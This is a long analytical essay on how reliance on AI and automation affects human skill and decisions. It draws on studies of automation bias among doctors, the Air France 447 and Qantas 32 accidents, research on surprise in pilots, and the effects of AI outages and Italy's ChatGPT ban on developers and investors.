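Trusting the sources was sensible on average. On questions that three doctors had rated, the system was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer and 65.8 percent of the time when most did not. But a doctor who relies on apparent support has little protection when a source seems to support a wrong answer. There were few such cases, and the doctors' own judgements determined which answers counted as supported. Some doctors may have found an answer convincing for other reasons and then read the source more generously.

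How rare harmful switches look depends on which cases researchers count. In the dermatology study, 23 of 736 decisions were harmful switches, or about 3 percent. But wrong advice can only cause a harmful switch when the doctor is right at first and the system is wrong. That happened 48 times, and the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of them, or 35 percent. The other six harmful switches fell outside those 48 cases, so wrong advice does not explain them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 percent. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, but the 560 also include assessments in which the AI was right. These 38 harmful switches outnumbered the 29 helpful ones. Time pressure did not change how often harmful switches happened, but it seemed to make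 the resulting errors larger.

Doctors also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In the dermatology study, they kept a wrong answer 61 times when the system had the right one, far more often than they abandoned a right answer for the system's wrong one. Medical Economics describes research in which having people check an AI that outperformed them made the results worse. Telling everyone to trust AI less would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. In an unfamiliar situation, trusting it less may prevent more errors, because the AI is wrong more often.

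### How far experience protects people

Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended on the suggestion and on their experience:

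| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the advice was right, so those results could not have been used to predict who would cope when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Some of this drop in accuracy may again come from losing the help of correct advice. But an inexperienced radiologist working alone would probably rate more than a fifth of mammograms correctly, so the wrong suggestions must have caused some of the drop.

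Experience also helped in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections. Its index of automation bias, where a value above 1 means the AI is misleading people, was 1.4 for medical students, 1.2 for doctors with up to five years of experience, 1.1 for those with six to ten, and 0.9 for those with eleven or more. The most experienced doctors were also less inclined to stick to a wrong diagnosis when the supposed AI offered the right one, so stubbornness does not explain their lower score. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced training strongly protected radiology residents, but it included only 20, and its discussion calls for larger studies.

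Years in practice can't fully explain who resists bad advice. Almost all the participants in the dermatology study were fully trained doctors, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after residency. Many participants still gave up right answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

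Warning people that an AI makes mistakes may help them notice when it is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with an AI's help. On the type of image where the AI gave wrong advice, people who had been told it was 20 percent wrong made errors 13 percent of the time. Those told it was 80 percent correct, which is the same information, made errors 20 percent of the time, and those told neither made errors 29 percent of the time. The task was simple and visual, so it's unclear how much such a warning would help a doctor judging an AI's plausible diagnosis.

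If experience protects people by giving them their own judgement to compare with the advice, it protects only those who have developed and maintained that judgement. Doctors with eleven years of practice learned much of their work before language models existed. Someone who has spent eleven years approving a model's diagnoses might be less able to resist its errors, but we can't determine this from these studies.

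### Misjudging one's own ability

People who cannot tell how well they would do without AI are unlikely to know when they need practice or help. A doctor might get 95 percent of cases right with AI but only 50 percent without it. If the AI fails on a case that is too hard for her alone, she should call a colleague. But if she believes she could get 90 percent of cases right alone, and so thinks she can handle this one, she won't call, and she probably won't have practised either.

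In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development without performers' awareness?*, Macnamara and colleagues (2024) propose that AI assistance might speed up skill decay in experts, hold back learning in novices, and keep both groups from noticing. The last claim is plausible because people usually judge their skill by their results, and good results with AI can hide a decline. But the paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment, so all three claims are hypotheses that need evidence from other studies.

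Some data exist on novices who don't notice. The Turkish students who practised with the tutoring chatbot wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. In the disc game, players with higher assisted scores tended to have lower unassisted ones, so a player who judged her own ability by her assisted score would have been wrong. But nobody asked the players what they believed, and the overestimate in the logic-puzzle experiment came from a statistical model.

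Evidence on professionals is thinner. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed autism with an AI support system and were right 62.5 percent of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0 percent when it was wrong. They felt more confident when using the system, though the increase, which the paper calls significant, narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.058). Their confidence did not depend on whether the system's suggestion was right. A clinician who feels equally sure of good and bad suggestions can't use that feeling to decide when to ask for a second opinion. But the study measured confidence in assisted decisions, and a clinician who misjudges those might still know quite well what she can do alone.

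Some people suspect that they have lost ability. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes an office worker in Seoul who worries about whether they could still write a good report without AI, and another who feels their ability to find problems shrinking. Two remarks to a newspaper are weak evidence of how common this suspicion is, or of whether either worker is right. Underrating oneself can also lead to mistakes, because a doctor who thinks she has lost her skill may give up a correct diagnosis when the AI disagrees.

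To test directly whether using AI distorts people's judgement of their own ability, researchers could ask experienced professionals who use it every day to predict how well they would do without it, and then take it away. They would need to compare the accuracy of these predictions with the accuracy of predictions by colleagues who had never used AI, because people without AI also misjudge themselves.

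## Deciding under surprise, time pressure and novelty

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis on an ordinary afternoon can look it up or ask a colleague. In an emergency she may have to decide within a minute, about something she has never seen before, and she may do worse than her skill would predict. A crisis can add five things to the ordinary loss of help, and any of them can occur without the others:

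- High stakes mean that a wrong decision would cost a great deal. A patient who takes three months to decide whether to have a risky operation faces high stakes without any hurry.
- Time pressure means having to act before there has been time to think. Contestants in a quick-fire quiz are under time pressure, though little depends on their answers.
- Surprise occurs when events contradict a person's understanding of what is going on. Someone who is sure she bought milk and finds none in the fridge is surprised, but she is in no danger.
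- Startle is a brief reflex, set off by something sudden and intense. People jump when a balloon bursts even if they watched someone stick the pin in.
- Novelty means that the person has not met this kind of situation before. Someone learning an unfamiliar board game has to cope with novelty, but she expected to.

Surprise and startle are easy to confuse because a loud alarm can cause both. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, explain that they do harm in different ways. Startle causes a burst of stress, which can disturb thinking and fine motor control. Surprise disrupts how people interpret events. They do this through a "frame", a set of connected knowledge and procedures such as those for a routine cruise. When surprised, they have to find another frame that fits, which takes effort and is harder under stress.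 They may stay confused or settle on a second frame that is also wrong.

When pilots are under heavy load in an abnormal event, their attention can narrow to one thing, their teamwork can break down, and they can decide hastily or lose track of which mode the automation is in (Chen, 2026). Startle and surprise may make all of these problems worse.

Automation also surprises people, because a complex system can change what it is doing for reasons its user can't see. Pilots seem to experience this fairly often, usually without consequences. Such a surprise becomes dangerous when the person also has little time and a lot to lose.

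### How experts decide quickly

The textbook method of listing the options, scoring each one and picking the best takes time that a fire commander doesn't have. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters, who had served for 23 years on average, about difficult fires they had commanded. They examined 156 points at which a commander could have done something else, and found signs that he had compared options side by side at fewer than 12 percent of them. At more than 80 percent, he had recognised the situation as typical and known what people typically do about it.

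The researchers called their account the recognition-primed decision model. Suppose a commander recognises a fire that is climbing inside a wall. From experience, he thinks of sending a crew to the floor above. He imagines them going up the stairs, realises that the stairs may already be burning, and has them use a ladder outside instead. He has tested one plan in his head and changed it without comparing it with another plan. If the first plan had seemed sound, he would have carried it out.

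The evidence comes from people's memories of their own thinking, which may make that thinking seem more orderly than it was. The commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between options, so the researchers had to infer what the alternatives had been. But the interviewers were not steering people towards recognition, because they first looked for signs of deliberate comparison and considered other descriptions only when they found none. The study shows how experienced people decide under pressure, but not how well they decide or how often the commanders recognised the wrong pattern.

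Recognition also requires a familiar pattern. In the 1980s the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine expertise, which makes people fast and accurate on familiar problems, from adaptive expertise, which lets them change a procedure or invent one because they understand why it works. A cook with routine expertise can bake a good cake from a recipe she has used for years. If she has no eggs, she needs to know what eggs do in the cake to choose a substitute. Bainbridge's operator needs adaptive expertise when he meets a fault that no manual covers. Reasoning from how something works is usually slower than recognising it, so time pressure does the most harm when people have no familiar pattern to recognise.

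Using AI could weaken either ability. People learn to recognise patterns by judging many cases and seeing how each one turned out. If an AI labels every case before the doctor looks, she sees as many cases but does less of the judging. Adaptive expertise probably grows when people work out why something failed, and someone who passes every fault to an AI gets little practice at that.

It is hard to say whether recognition or adaptive expertise is more at risk. The Polish colonoscopy study measured something close to recognition, since spotting a growth depends largely on having seen many. The developers who learned a programming library with a chatbot fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors, which is closer to adaptive expertise. Neither study set out to separate the two. A direct test would compare habitual AI users, working without the AI, with people who had kept practising,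 both on familiar cases with a tight time limit and on cases where the usual response fails.

### Familiar emergencies at unexpected moments

Pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they often know which one is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training, both in the usual way and unexpectedly. According to Landman and colleagues, the pilots took longer to respond to the unexpected emergencies and had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned. Landman and colleagues also note that the study did not report any check that the unexpected versions had surprised the pilots.

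Landman and colleagues added that check in their own experiment with 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilots received a briefing on the recovery procedure and practised getting out of eight stalls and other abnormal positions in a simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and half faced the unexpected one first.

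To create the surprise, the researchers told the pilots that they had moved on to an experiment about illusions of movement. Just before the stall, they asked each pilot to rate how sick he felt on a scale mounted low in the cockpit, so he was looking away from the instruments. A sudden tailwind then cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator silently trimmed the nose upwards. On a scale from 0 to 10, pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 on average, compared with 1.4 when they had expected the stall.

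The table shows how many of the 20 pilots followed each part of the procedure.

| Part of the procedure | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off automatic thrust before making other inputs | 11 | 6 |
| Lower the nose first, before any strong roll or rudder input | 16 | 6 |
| Lower the nose promptly and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

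All four differences were statistically significant, and no pilot followed more of the procedure when surprised than when prepared. Pilots first responded after 4.1 seconds when surprised, compared with 2.0 seconds when prepared. But they all recovered, and on average they lost only 185 feet more altitude when surprised.

The distraction may have caused some of the harm. During the stall, one wing dropped further the longer the pilot waited. A pilot who had been looking at the sickness scale would have looked up to find the aircraft leaning more steeply, which gave him a reason to level the wings immediately. Doing so forcefully counted against him in the second row of the table. The researchers acknowledge that the distraction probably affected the response times, but they don't separate its effect on the other results.

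The researchers also lacked the means and qualifications to train the pilots to full proficiency, and about half the pilots failed on some parts of the procedure even when they knew the stall was coming. Better-trained pilots might be less affected by surprise. On the other hand, the pilots did not feel significantly more anxious in the unexpected stall than in the expected one. In a real aircraft they probably would, and surprise could then have a larger effect.

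This experiment has an advantage over most of the evidence on skill decay, because each pilot served as his own comparison. He had nearly the same skill in both stalls, and he performed worse in one of them. An employer who announces the date of a test without AI may therefore get a flattering estimate of *d*. The experiment doesn't reveal whether people who depend on automation suffer more from surprise than people who keep in practice. (For training, Landman (2018) found that less predictable and more varied simulator sessions carried over better to unexpected situations.)

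### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. People often cite the accident as a case of pilots who had forgotten how to fly. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, published its final report in 2012, after searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet, at night and near storm clouds. The captain had left to rest around 2:00, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The co-pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, while his colleague was 37 and had 6,547. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

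| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The aircraft rolled to the right. The younger co-pilot took the controls, corrected the roll and pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded briefly twice. |
| 2:10:16 | The older co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds". The nose kept rising, to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed rapidly. |
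| 2:10:25–2:10:50 | The older co-pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The younger one lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. The speed display on the left recovered after 29 seconds. The older co-pilot began calling the captain. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The younger co-pilot set full thrust and pulled the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. |
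| 2:11:42 | The captain returned. The stall warning stopped within seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 2:12–2:14 | The crew tried various inputs without identifying the stall. For a time, both co-pilots moved their controls at once. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings ended. |

The sequence took less than four and a half minutes, and the time for an easy recovery was much shorter. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA judged that by about 2:12, only an extremely determined crew who understood the situation might have regained control.

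The handling went wrong first. The BEA describes the younger co-pilot's inputs as abrupt and excessive. Its simulation suggests that if he had not touched the controls in the first minute, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed altitude. Startle can explain why he first pulled back, but not why he kept doing so. The investigators could offer only possible reasons for that, such as being absorbed by the roll or acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

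Their understanding failed in a less obvious way. Both co-pilots correctly realised within about ten seconds that the airspeed readings had gone. But neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives a nose angle and a thrust setting that keep the aircraft safe while the crew work out what is wrong. The younger one may have believed that they were flying too fast. He reduced thrust at one point. Later he said he had the impression of speed, and he tried to extend the speedbrakes.

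He also set full thrust and held the nose at around 12 degrees. The BEA suggests that he may have remembered this from the response to a stall warning just after take-off, when the engines have power to spare, which they don't at 37,000 feet. If so, he made a recognition-primed decision using a pattern from the wrong phase of flight. He never explained what he was doing, so we can't be sure.

The displays made things worse. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no message on the screen identified this as the cause of the other failures. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which could have encouraged the pilots to fear going too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and when the stall warning started it was displaying a command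 to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the flight director probably influenced the younger co-pilot. If so, that would be automation bias, because the audible stall warning contradicted it.

The stall warning could mislead the crew because it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the system treated its readings as invalid. When the younger co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

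All three pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, the younger co-pilot only four months earlier. But in that exercise the fault occurred shortly after take-off, without any alarms, and the aircraft kept its automatic protection against stalling. The real failure came at high altitude with a string of messages, and the protection was gone. The co-pilots had done their stall exercises at around 10,000 feet, knowing in advance what would happen, and had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. So they lacked an important part of the skill they needed because they had never learned it, not because it had faded through disuse.

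The crew lost time and information because they coordinated poorly. The captain left without formally naming a deputy, and the less experienced co-pilot implicitly took that role. The other co-pilot, who was older, naturally took the lead once things went wrong. On this aircraft, one pilot can't easily see how the other is moving his control stick, and the older co-pilot told the younger one to descend without giving him a target. When the older co-pilot briefly took control, the younger one took it back almost at once without saying so. The aircraft was already falling when the captain returned. He had the most experience of the three, but he hadn't seen how the fall began and didn't understand the situation, and nobody had time to explain it.

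### Why one accident cannot show that dependence was the cause

A critic of automation would expect several of these findings. The autopilot did nearly all the flying at high altitude, so the pilots never learned to do it themselves. An internal Air France safety report had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly and that general aeronautical knowledge had declined. The older co-pilot had made only nine landings in the previous six months.

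To blame the crash of Air France 447 on dependence, we would have to know that a comparable crew with more practice would have recovered. We can't test this directly, and the closest comparison is the BEA's review of 17 similar events. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse, rarely used the airspeed procedure, and often thought the stall warning made no sense. In one case both pilots pulled the nose up and set off the stall warning several times, yet the aircraft strayed by less than 600 feet. These crews presumably relied on automation about as much as the Air France crew did. Their reliance may explain why so many pilots reacted badly, but it can't by itself explain why one aircraft crashed and the others did not.

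Lack of practice could still have made the accident more likely. To find out, we would need to know how much each of these crews had practised and whether the less practised ones strayed further from their flight path. The flights also differed in many other ways. A display that named the fault, a captain in his seat or a stall warning that kept sounding might have saved this one.

False airspeed readings also brought nearly all the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues close to a stall. If this emergency is simply very hard, people who read the transcript afterwards, knowing what the crew did not, overestimate *u*.

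### Qantas 32

Seventeen months later, another Airbus crew faced a flood of automated messages and landed safely. The Australian investigators' final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (ATSB, 2013), describes how an engine burst on an A380 climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Pieces of a turbine disc tore through the wing, opened a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring (Lacagnina, *Uncontained Failure*, 2013).

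The cockpit display first warned that the engine was overheating, then showed many other faults, more than 50 by some accounts. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* lists some of them: two other engines running in a degraded mode, low hydraulic pressure, failed electrical systems, wing slats that did not work, and reduced protection against leaving the safe range of flight. The crew worked through the required actions, returned to Singapore and landed.

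The Qantas and Air France emergencies are too different to show that the Qantas crew had kept skills that the Air France crew had lost. The damage to the Qantas A380 was far worse than the ice in the Air France aircraft's three probes, which cleared within about a minute. But the Qantas crew heard loud bangs, and an engine warning immediately pointed them to the right part of the aircraft. They then had time to deal with the other messages in turn. On the Air France flight, no message identified the fault, and the crew had less than a minute before it became a much larger one.

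So the number of alarms is a poor guide to how hard an emergency is. It matters more whether people can keep the situation stable while they think, and whether the first thing they see leads them to the right frame. The Qantas flight shows that a crew used to a highly automated aircraft can manage when many of its systems fail at once, but it is only one case, and nobody knows how often other crews would have done the same.

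### For whom is the situation new?

Pilots, engineers and regulators can differ on whether a failure is new. Ice in the airspeed probes surprised the crew of Air France 447, but the industry already knew about the problem. Air France pilots had reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009. The airline had decided to replace the probes and modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. The automation also rejected the conflicting readings and handed control to the pilots, as its designers intended.

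In such a case, the situation is new only to the person who has to act. A good AI could help a great deal, because someone else has already faced the problem and written down what to do. It might have told the co-pilots which procedure to use. Being without the AI at that moment would be a serious disadvantage, and better general practice might not make up for it.

An experienced person can also do better than the machine, as long as she is still willing to overrule it. For example, a navigation app may send an ambulance down a road that flooded an hour ago, when the driver can see the water. A driver who has come to depend on the app could be much worse off than one who has kept her own knowledge of the streets and already has another route in mind.

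Sometimes neither the user nor anyone whose work went into the AI has met the situation before. The user's sense of recognizing the situation is then unreliable, and the AI may produce a confident answer based on cases that only look similar. Adaptive expertise helps, as does time to try something small and watch what happens.

### AI in unfamiliar environments

It is quickly becoming less safe to assume that AI will be the weaker partner when nobody has seen the problem before. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI handles new problems, released ARC-AGI-3. The test places an AI in simple games it has not seen, without instructions, and it must discover the rules and the aim by acting. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.50 percent for the best leading AI model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*,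 published that September, the foundation reported 62.7 percent for a new model.

The second figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which used OpenAI features for managing what the model had seen so far. The standard score is fairer for comparing models, but the gap shows that performance in an unfamiliar environment can depend heavily on the setup around a model, which a user in an emergency is unlikely to have tested.

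This is evidence that AI can handle some unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that AI can handle emergencies. The games are turn-based, so a model can take any amount of time to decide without the situation getting worse. A wrong move loses some progress but doesn't kill anyone, so experimenting is a good strategy. The display is accurate, and each game has a solution. By contrast, the crew of Air France 447 had false readings, an aircraft that kept moving while they thought, and a colleague whose intentions they had to guess.

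The test also measures the AI working alone, whereas in an emergency a person usually has to decide whether to follow its advice. A model that does well in most unfamiliar games may still fail in a particular emergency without any sign of it.

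## When an AI service stops for everyone at once

People in trouble at work ask colleagues for help, as the co-pilots of Air France 447 did when they called their captain back to the cockpit. An engineer whose AI assistant stops working can ask the person at the next desk. But if that person relies on the same assistant, she has lost it at the same moment and has problems with her own work to fix.

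Engineers call it a common-cause failure when systems meant to back each other up fail together because they share a cause. Suppose two AI services are each down 2 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 percent of the time, or about three and a half hours a year. But if a quarter of each service's downtime comes from failures at a cloud company that hosts them both, both are down at least 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. A firm that pays for a second service as insurance may be getting much less protection than it thinks.

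The experiments that take AI away from individuals leave this out, because everyone else keeps theirs.

### A team sized for assisted work

An employer whose staff work faster with AI may decide it needs fewer of them. In an invented example, a power company's fault desk receives 120 reports an hour on an ordinary day. A practised worker sorts 10 an hour alone and 20 with AI. The company staffs each shift for a third more reports than usual, so it employed 16 people per shift before AI and now employs 8. Then a storm raises reports to 180 an hour for four hours, and the AI goes down at the start.

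| Team | Reports sorted per hour | Backlog after four hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 people, never had AI | 160 | 80 |
| 8 people, AI working | 160 | 80 |
| 8 people, AI down, still in practice | 80 | 400 |
| 8 people, AI down, out of practice (7 an hour each) | 56 | 496 |

With the AI working, the small team copes as well as the old one. Without it, the small team's backlog is 416 reports larger than the old team's would be if the staff are out of practice. The missing eight people account for 320 of those reports, and lost skill accounts for 96. So a manager could test every employee without AI, find that they had all kept their ability, and still be badly unprepared for an outage.

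The company could borrow staff from a neighbouring one, unless the neighbour uses the same AI service and has made the same cuts. It could also sort the dangerous reports first, but somebody has to read each report to learn whether it's dangerous. The table shows only how many reports people sort. A team that is 400 behind may also hurry and make worse decisions, such as sending a repair crew to the wrong street.

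### How often services fail, and why

AI services fail often enough for dependence on them to matter. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a register of outages from January 2025 to October 2026, using status pages, engineering reports and news. Among 17 companies that run their own AI models, it lists 709 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day. OpenAI had 175 of these, totalling 887 hours, and Anthropic had 303, totalling 838 hours. Each total is less than 6 percent of the period, but still far more than most people would accept from their electricity supply.

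Many of these disruptions were probably partial. The Asia Business Daily's *How Many Times This Year?* counted only three disruptions of ChatGPT in 2026 by 12 May. In the latest, users had trouble uploading files and using OpenAI's online coding service.

Where a company named a cause, 27 percent of disruptions came from a cloud service it depended on and 19 percent from too much demand. These shares are rough because 95 percent of status reports gave no cause. Either problem could undermine a plan to switch to a rival service. For example, two AI companies may rent computers from the same cloud provider. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world, as Oh, Lee and colleagues recount in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026).

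Overload is the more worrying cause in an emergency. If a storm or a cyberattack sends millions of people to the same AI for advice, the surge in requests could shut down the service just when they need it. People who then switch to a second service could overload that one too. Wu's register can't be used to tell whether this has happened, because it doesn't link outages to emergencies.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

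The largest withdrawal that researchers have studied began on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service returned about four weeks later. Software developers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so they can serve as a comparison group.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. On an average day, about 23 percent of users produced some output. The ban's estimated effect on that share was +0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.9 to +2.1, so a large immediate fall is unlikely. However, users' likelihood of closing an "issue" (a reported bug or request) fell by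 nearly a third.

Less experienced users seem to have done better without ChatGPT. The share who produced something rose by about 2 percentage points, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on answers they couldn't recognise as faulty, but say that ChatGPT may also just have been a distraction. They define "less experienced" broadly, as anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, so the group includes some people who had been programming for six years or more.

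The ban was also incomplete. Italians searched much more for VPNs, which hide a user's location, and made more use of Tor, a network with a similar effect. GitHub Copilot kept working throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound on the effect of losing ChatGPT. That seems right for developers in general, but the estimates are even less informative about the effect of losing every AI tool at once.

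The other problem is the short window. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) argue that software development runs in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so four days can miss most of the effect. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards. Over the whole ban, they found that productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent. Developers' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4 percent. When ChatGPT came back, activities such as reviewing each other's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6 percent.

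The two studies disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, so they should have lost the most when access ended. Perhaps beginners worked harder for a few days and then slowed down, since the benefit that Kreitmeir and Raschky found was already shrinking by the end of the four days they studied. But the studies used different comparison countries and different measures of output, so the disagreement may have nothing to do with timing. The longer study is the better guide to a long withdrawal, while the shorter one is more relevant to an outage of a day or two.

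A fall of 6.4 percent is small next to the gains from AI in experiments. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, and generally less in natural experiments such as this one. They take the pattern as a sign that AI is hard to fit into real work. The difference could also arise partly because the average includes developers who did not use ChatGPT. If only a quarter of Italian developers used it and each of them lost 25 percent of their output, the average loss would be about 6 percent.

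ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began. Nearly all these developers had learned to program without it and had had little time to forget anything, so hardly any of the drop during the ban came from skills lost through dependence. A ban in 2026 would take much better tools away from people who had used AI for years, and I would be surprised if the drop were as small.

### Four days without a language model

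Counts of GitHub activity can't show what people do differently when AI is unavailable. Oh and colleagues asked ten people in South Korea, six of them students, to stop using language models for four working days. All were frequent users, and some used a model more than 20 times a day. Together they wrote 200 diary entries and then gave interviews.

Many participants put tasks off until the study was over or dropped them. Some accepted lower standards. One graduate student, for example, stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Several had forgotten how long things take without AI, and one adjusted her schedule or worked overtime to compensate. Ordinary web searches felt like hard work. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But participants also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own.

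They were also reluctant to ask other people for help, because they expected to be a burden. Those who did ask sometimes found a person more useful than the AI. In an outage, asking a colleague may be the quickest fallback, and people who have lost the habit may wait too long to do it. Asking would probably be harder in a real outage than in the study, where the participants' colleagues still had their AI.

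The study is small, and nobody measured the participants' work, so it can't establish that they made worse decisions. They knew the AI would be back in four days, so it was quite sensible to postpone things. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due that week. The people and tasks that depend most on AI may therefore be missing from the results. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit discussions of ChatGPT's December 2024 outage, has the opposite bias, because people who carried on happily without ChatGPT had less reason to post.

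A sudden outage might also leave people worse off than if they had never expected help. Someone who has planned an afternoon's work around an AI has to make a new plan with less time left, and may be too quick to accept the next advice they get. Neither the Italian studies nor the diaries can test this hypothesis.

### Programs that keep running

Some work done with AI continues when the AI stops. Wu compared the outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade on small price differences between exchanges. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to about two thirds of its usual level (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92). Programs already in use kept trading at their normal rate.

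Some of the missing work was only delayed. Releases were low again two days after the disruption and appeared to rebound on the third day, although the rebound was not statistically significant. Over the four days, releases were about 15 percent below normal, with an interval that barely excludes no change. Wu could not see who used AI and inferred its use from the drop in releases. The pattern was less consistent on Base, a second blockchain, where the hourly number of new trading programs did not change when Wu combined the outages of all the AI companies.

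If the result holds up, an organisation is safer using AI in advance to produce something that works without it, such as a tested program or a written procedure, than asking it for advice as each case arrives. The call-centre workers who stayed faster during outages had something similar in their heads. But if a program breaks during an outage, someone has to repair code that an AI may have written, without the AI's help.

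### Less trading, or worse trading?

Most of these studies measure how much people do, not how well they decide. Research on investors comes closest to measuring the quality of decisions. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that people traded fewer shares when ChatGPT was down, especially shares in companies that had just released news. *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) found that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell about 6 percent across eight major outages in 2023.

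During the outages, trades also moved prices less and prices varied less. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a loss of informed trading, because without ChatGPT fewer investors could digest the news quickly enough to act on it. They also found that trading with AI made share prices reflect companies' real value better in the long run, so by their account an outage makes investors' collective decisions worse.

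*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) found similar changes among small investors but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The working paper compares 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day in the previous five trading days. During the outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent, their opinions became more varied, share prices moved together less, and volatility fell by 9 percent. The paper argues that ChatGPT had been giving many people similar answers, which led them to overreact together.

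Later price movements can help distinguish the two explanations. If people sell because they have learned something true, the price should stay down, whereas if they have overreacted, it should recover. When ChatGPT was available, He found that prices tended to fall briefly further after heavy selling by small investors, then recover over several days. This pattern disappeared during outages. That supports overreaction, but several of the estimates are only weakly significant, and buying showed no such clear pattern. The data also lacked records of individual trading accounts, so nobody knows which investors had been using ChatGPT. Both explanations could be true, since Cheng and colleagues found the strongest effects in companies owned by institutions that trade often, and these institutions may use ChatGPT better than small investors do.

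*Generative AI and Asset Management* comes closer to measuring the quality of decisions by looking at returns. It reports that hedge funds using generative AI earned 3 to 5 percent more per year than those that did not, and it uses ChatGPT outages to check that AI was the cause. Other kinds of funds had no significant gain. Some users would evidently make worse decisions when the service stops, but yearly returns are weak evidence of how a fund manager would decide in a crisis without AI.

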